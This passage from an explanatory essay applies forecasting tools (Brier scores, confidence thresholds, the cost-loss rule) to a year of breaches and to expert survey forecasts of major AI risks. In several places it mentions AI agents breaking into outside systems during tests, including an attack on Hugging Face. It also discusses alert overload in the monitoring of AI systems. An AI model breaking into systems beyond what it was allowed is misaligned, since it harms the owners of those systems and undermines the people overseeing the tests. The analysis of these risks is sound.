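Withholding the forecast for the dangerous month makes the forecaster's record look better. The eleven published forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and including that month would raise the average to 0.064. Coverage is 92%, but the missing month accounts for 0.40 of the 0.95 breaches expected over the year, or 42%. An error-coverage curve doesn't show this because it weights every forecast equally, regardless of how much harm the event would do.

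A reader who knows the threshold could treat silence as a warning, since it implies a risk between 20% and 80%. Publishing the 40% forecast would be simpler and would give the reader more information, because silence could mean a 25% risk or a 75% risk, which may call for very different responses.

The threshold would also have hidden the late corrections to the base rate. With the 30-month record, the chance of no breach was at least 87.5% on all four dates in the table, so the forecaster would have published "no" every time while the estimated risk quadrupled. With the record that starts in February 2025, confidence in "no" falls to 79% on 24 September, just too low to publish. Whether the forecaster published a forecast would therefore depend on the start date they chose for the record.

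### Acting on a low probability

Someone deciding whether to take a precaution doesn't need a confident forecast. Under the cost-loss rule, they should act when

probability of the event > cost of the precaution / loss that the precaution would avoid.

The precaution costs the same whether or not the event would have happened. The expected cost of doing nothing is the probability of the event times the loss it would cause. If that is more than the precaution costs, taking the precaution is cheaper on average.

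Suppose a government office can pay for independent checks of every developer's test environments, and a month of checks would prevent a breach costing $1 million. The table compares the price of the checks with the Laplace estimates from the 30-month record.

| Cost of checks per month | Act when the risk exceeds | When the estimate first justified acting |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2% | 1 July (3.1%) |
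| $50,000 | 5% | 30 July (6.3%) |
| $100,000 | 10% | 24 September (12.5%) |
| $300,000 | 30% | Never, though a 40% forecast would |

On 1 July the office could have been 97% confident that July would pass without a breach and still have had good reason to pay for cheap checks. These probabilities are for a breach anywhere. A company deciding whether to protect its own systems would have to use the much smaller probability that it would be breached itself.

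The rule also shows what a 40% forecast is worth. In the year with eleven months at 5% and one at 40%, with checks at $100,000 a month, never checking has an expected cost of $950,000, and checking every month costs $1.2 million. Checking only in the 40% month has an expected cost of $650,000, including possible breaches in the other months. The forecast saves $300,000 on average compared with never checking, even though a breach in that month is less likely than not.

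Critics of low thresholds can reply that frequent alarms take up resources and that people may start ignoring them. If the office acts whenever the risk exceeds 2%, it will act in every month with a 5% risk, and 19 out of 20 of those alarms will not be followed by an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden in the automated monitoring of AI systems, where people have to sort and verify large numbers of alerts. They expect it to become harder to catch incidents without overwhelming the people who check the alerts.

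This is a good reason to raise the threshold for acting, but probably not by very much. Suppose checks cost $20,000 and each false alarm does a further $50,000 of harm by making people less likely to respond to the next one. The office should then act when

*p* × $1,000,000 > $20,000 + (1 − *p*) × $50,000,

which means when the risk exceeds 6.7%, not 2%. To justify waiting for 80%, each false alarm would have to do $3.9 million of harm, almost four times as much as a breach. With a more expensive precaution, such as halting all tests, the threshold would be higher. An office could therefore use cheap checks at low probabilities and keep the costly measures for higher ones.

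Better signals would reduce false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries formally collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near misses are useful for forecasting because they're usually more common than the events themselves. The failed attempts on the Canadian website might have raised a forecaster's estimate before the July attack, but they became public only on 28 September. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI has conceded that it had warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach that could have prompted an earlier response.

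The cost-loss rule is less reliable for the worst events, because their probability and the loss they would cause are little more than guesses. A large enough assumed loss can justify almost any precaution.

### Forecasts of major AI risks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth survey of its LEAP panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Some of the breaches had already happened by then, but none was public.

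The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. With an 80% confidence threshold, the panel would publish a confident "no" for 2031 and nothing for 2035 or 2050, although the forecasts are all for the same growing risk. Under the cost-loss rule, a 16% chance of losing $100 billion would justify spending up to $16 billion on a precaution that was certain to prevent the loss.

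The survey also asked about outcomes under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the experts' medians.

| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
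|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Forecasters can't settle such a difference by comparing track records. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, a forecast of 1% will have a Brier score only about 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 0.08%, and both would pass almost any confidence threshold.

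The cybercrime forecasts are much easier to check, since the FBI reports losses every year, including nearly $21 billion for 2025. The experts were far from certain how losses would change, giving a one-in-four chance that they would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. But only forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored, and several years of losses will already be public by the time anyone knows which scenario that is.

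Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

That last question almost resolved on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute left the question open because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected the government to step in that summer would have been right about its willingness to act but would have received no credit.

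The survey's published highlights include no forecast of agents breaking into outside systems during tests. The nearest evidence is the panelists' view of what might cause a major harm event. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, ahead of military systems, transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. But they were considering harm on a far larger scale than these breaches seem to have caused.

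Other people had warned about AI-powered hacking well before 2026. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI itself had done so for nearly a decade, and calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. California has a legal interest in that claim. A general warning with no date or probability also can't be scored for accuracy. Such a warning could have justified checking the test environments, but it gave no way to tell whether July was more dangerous than any other month.
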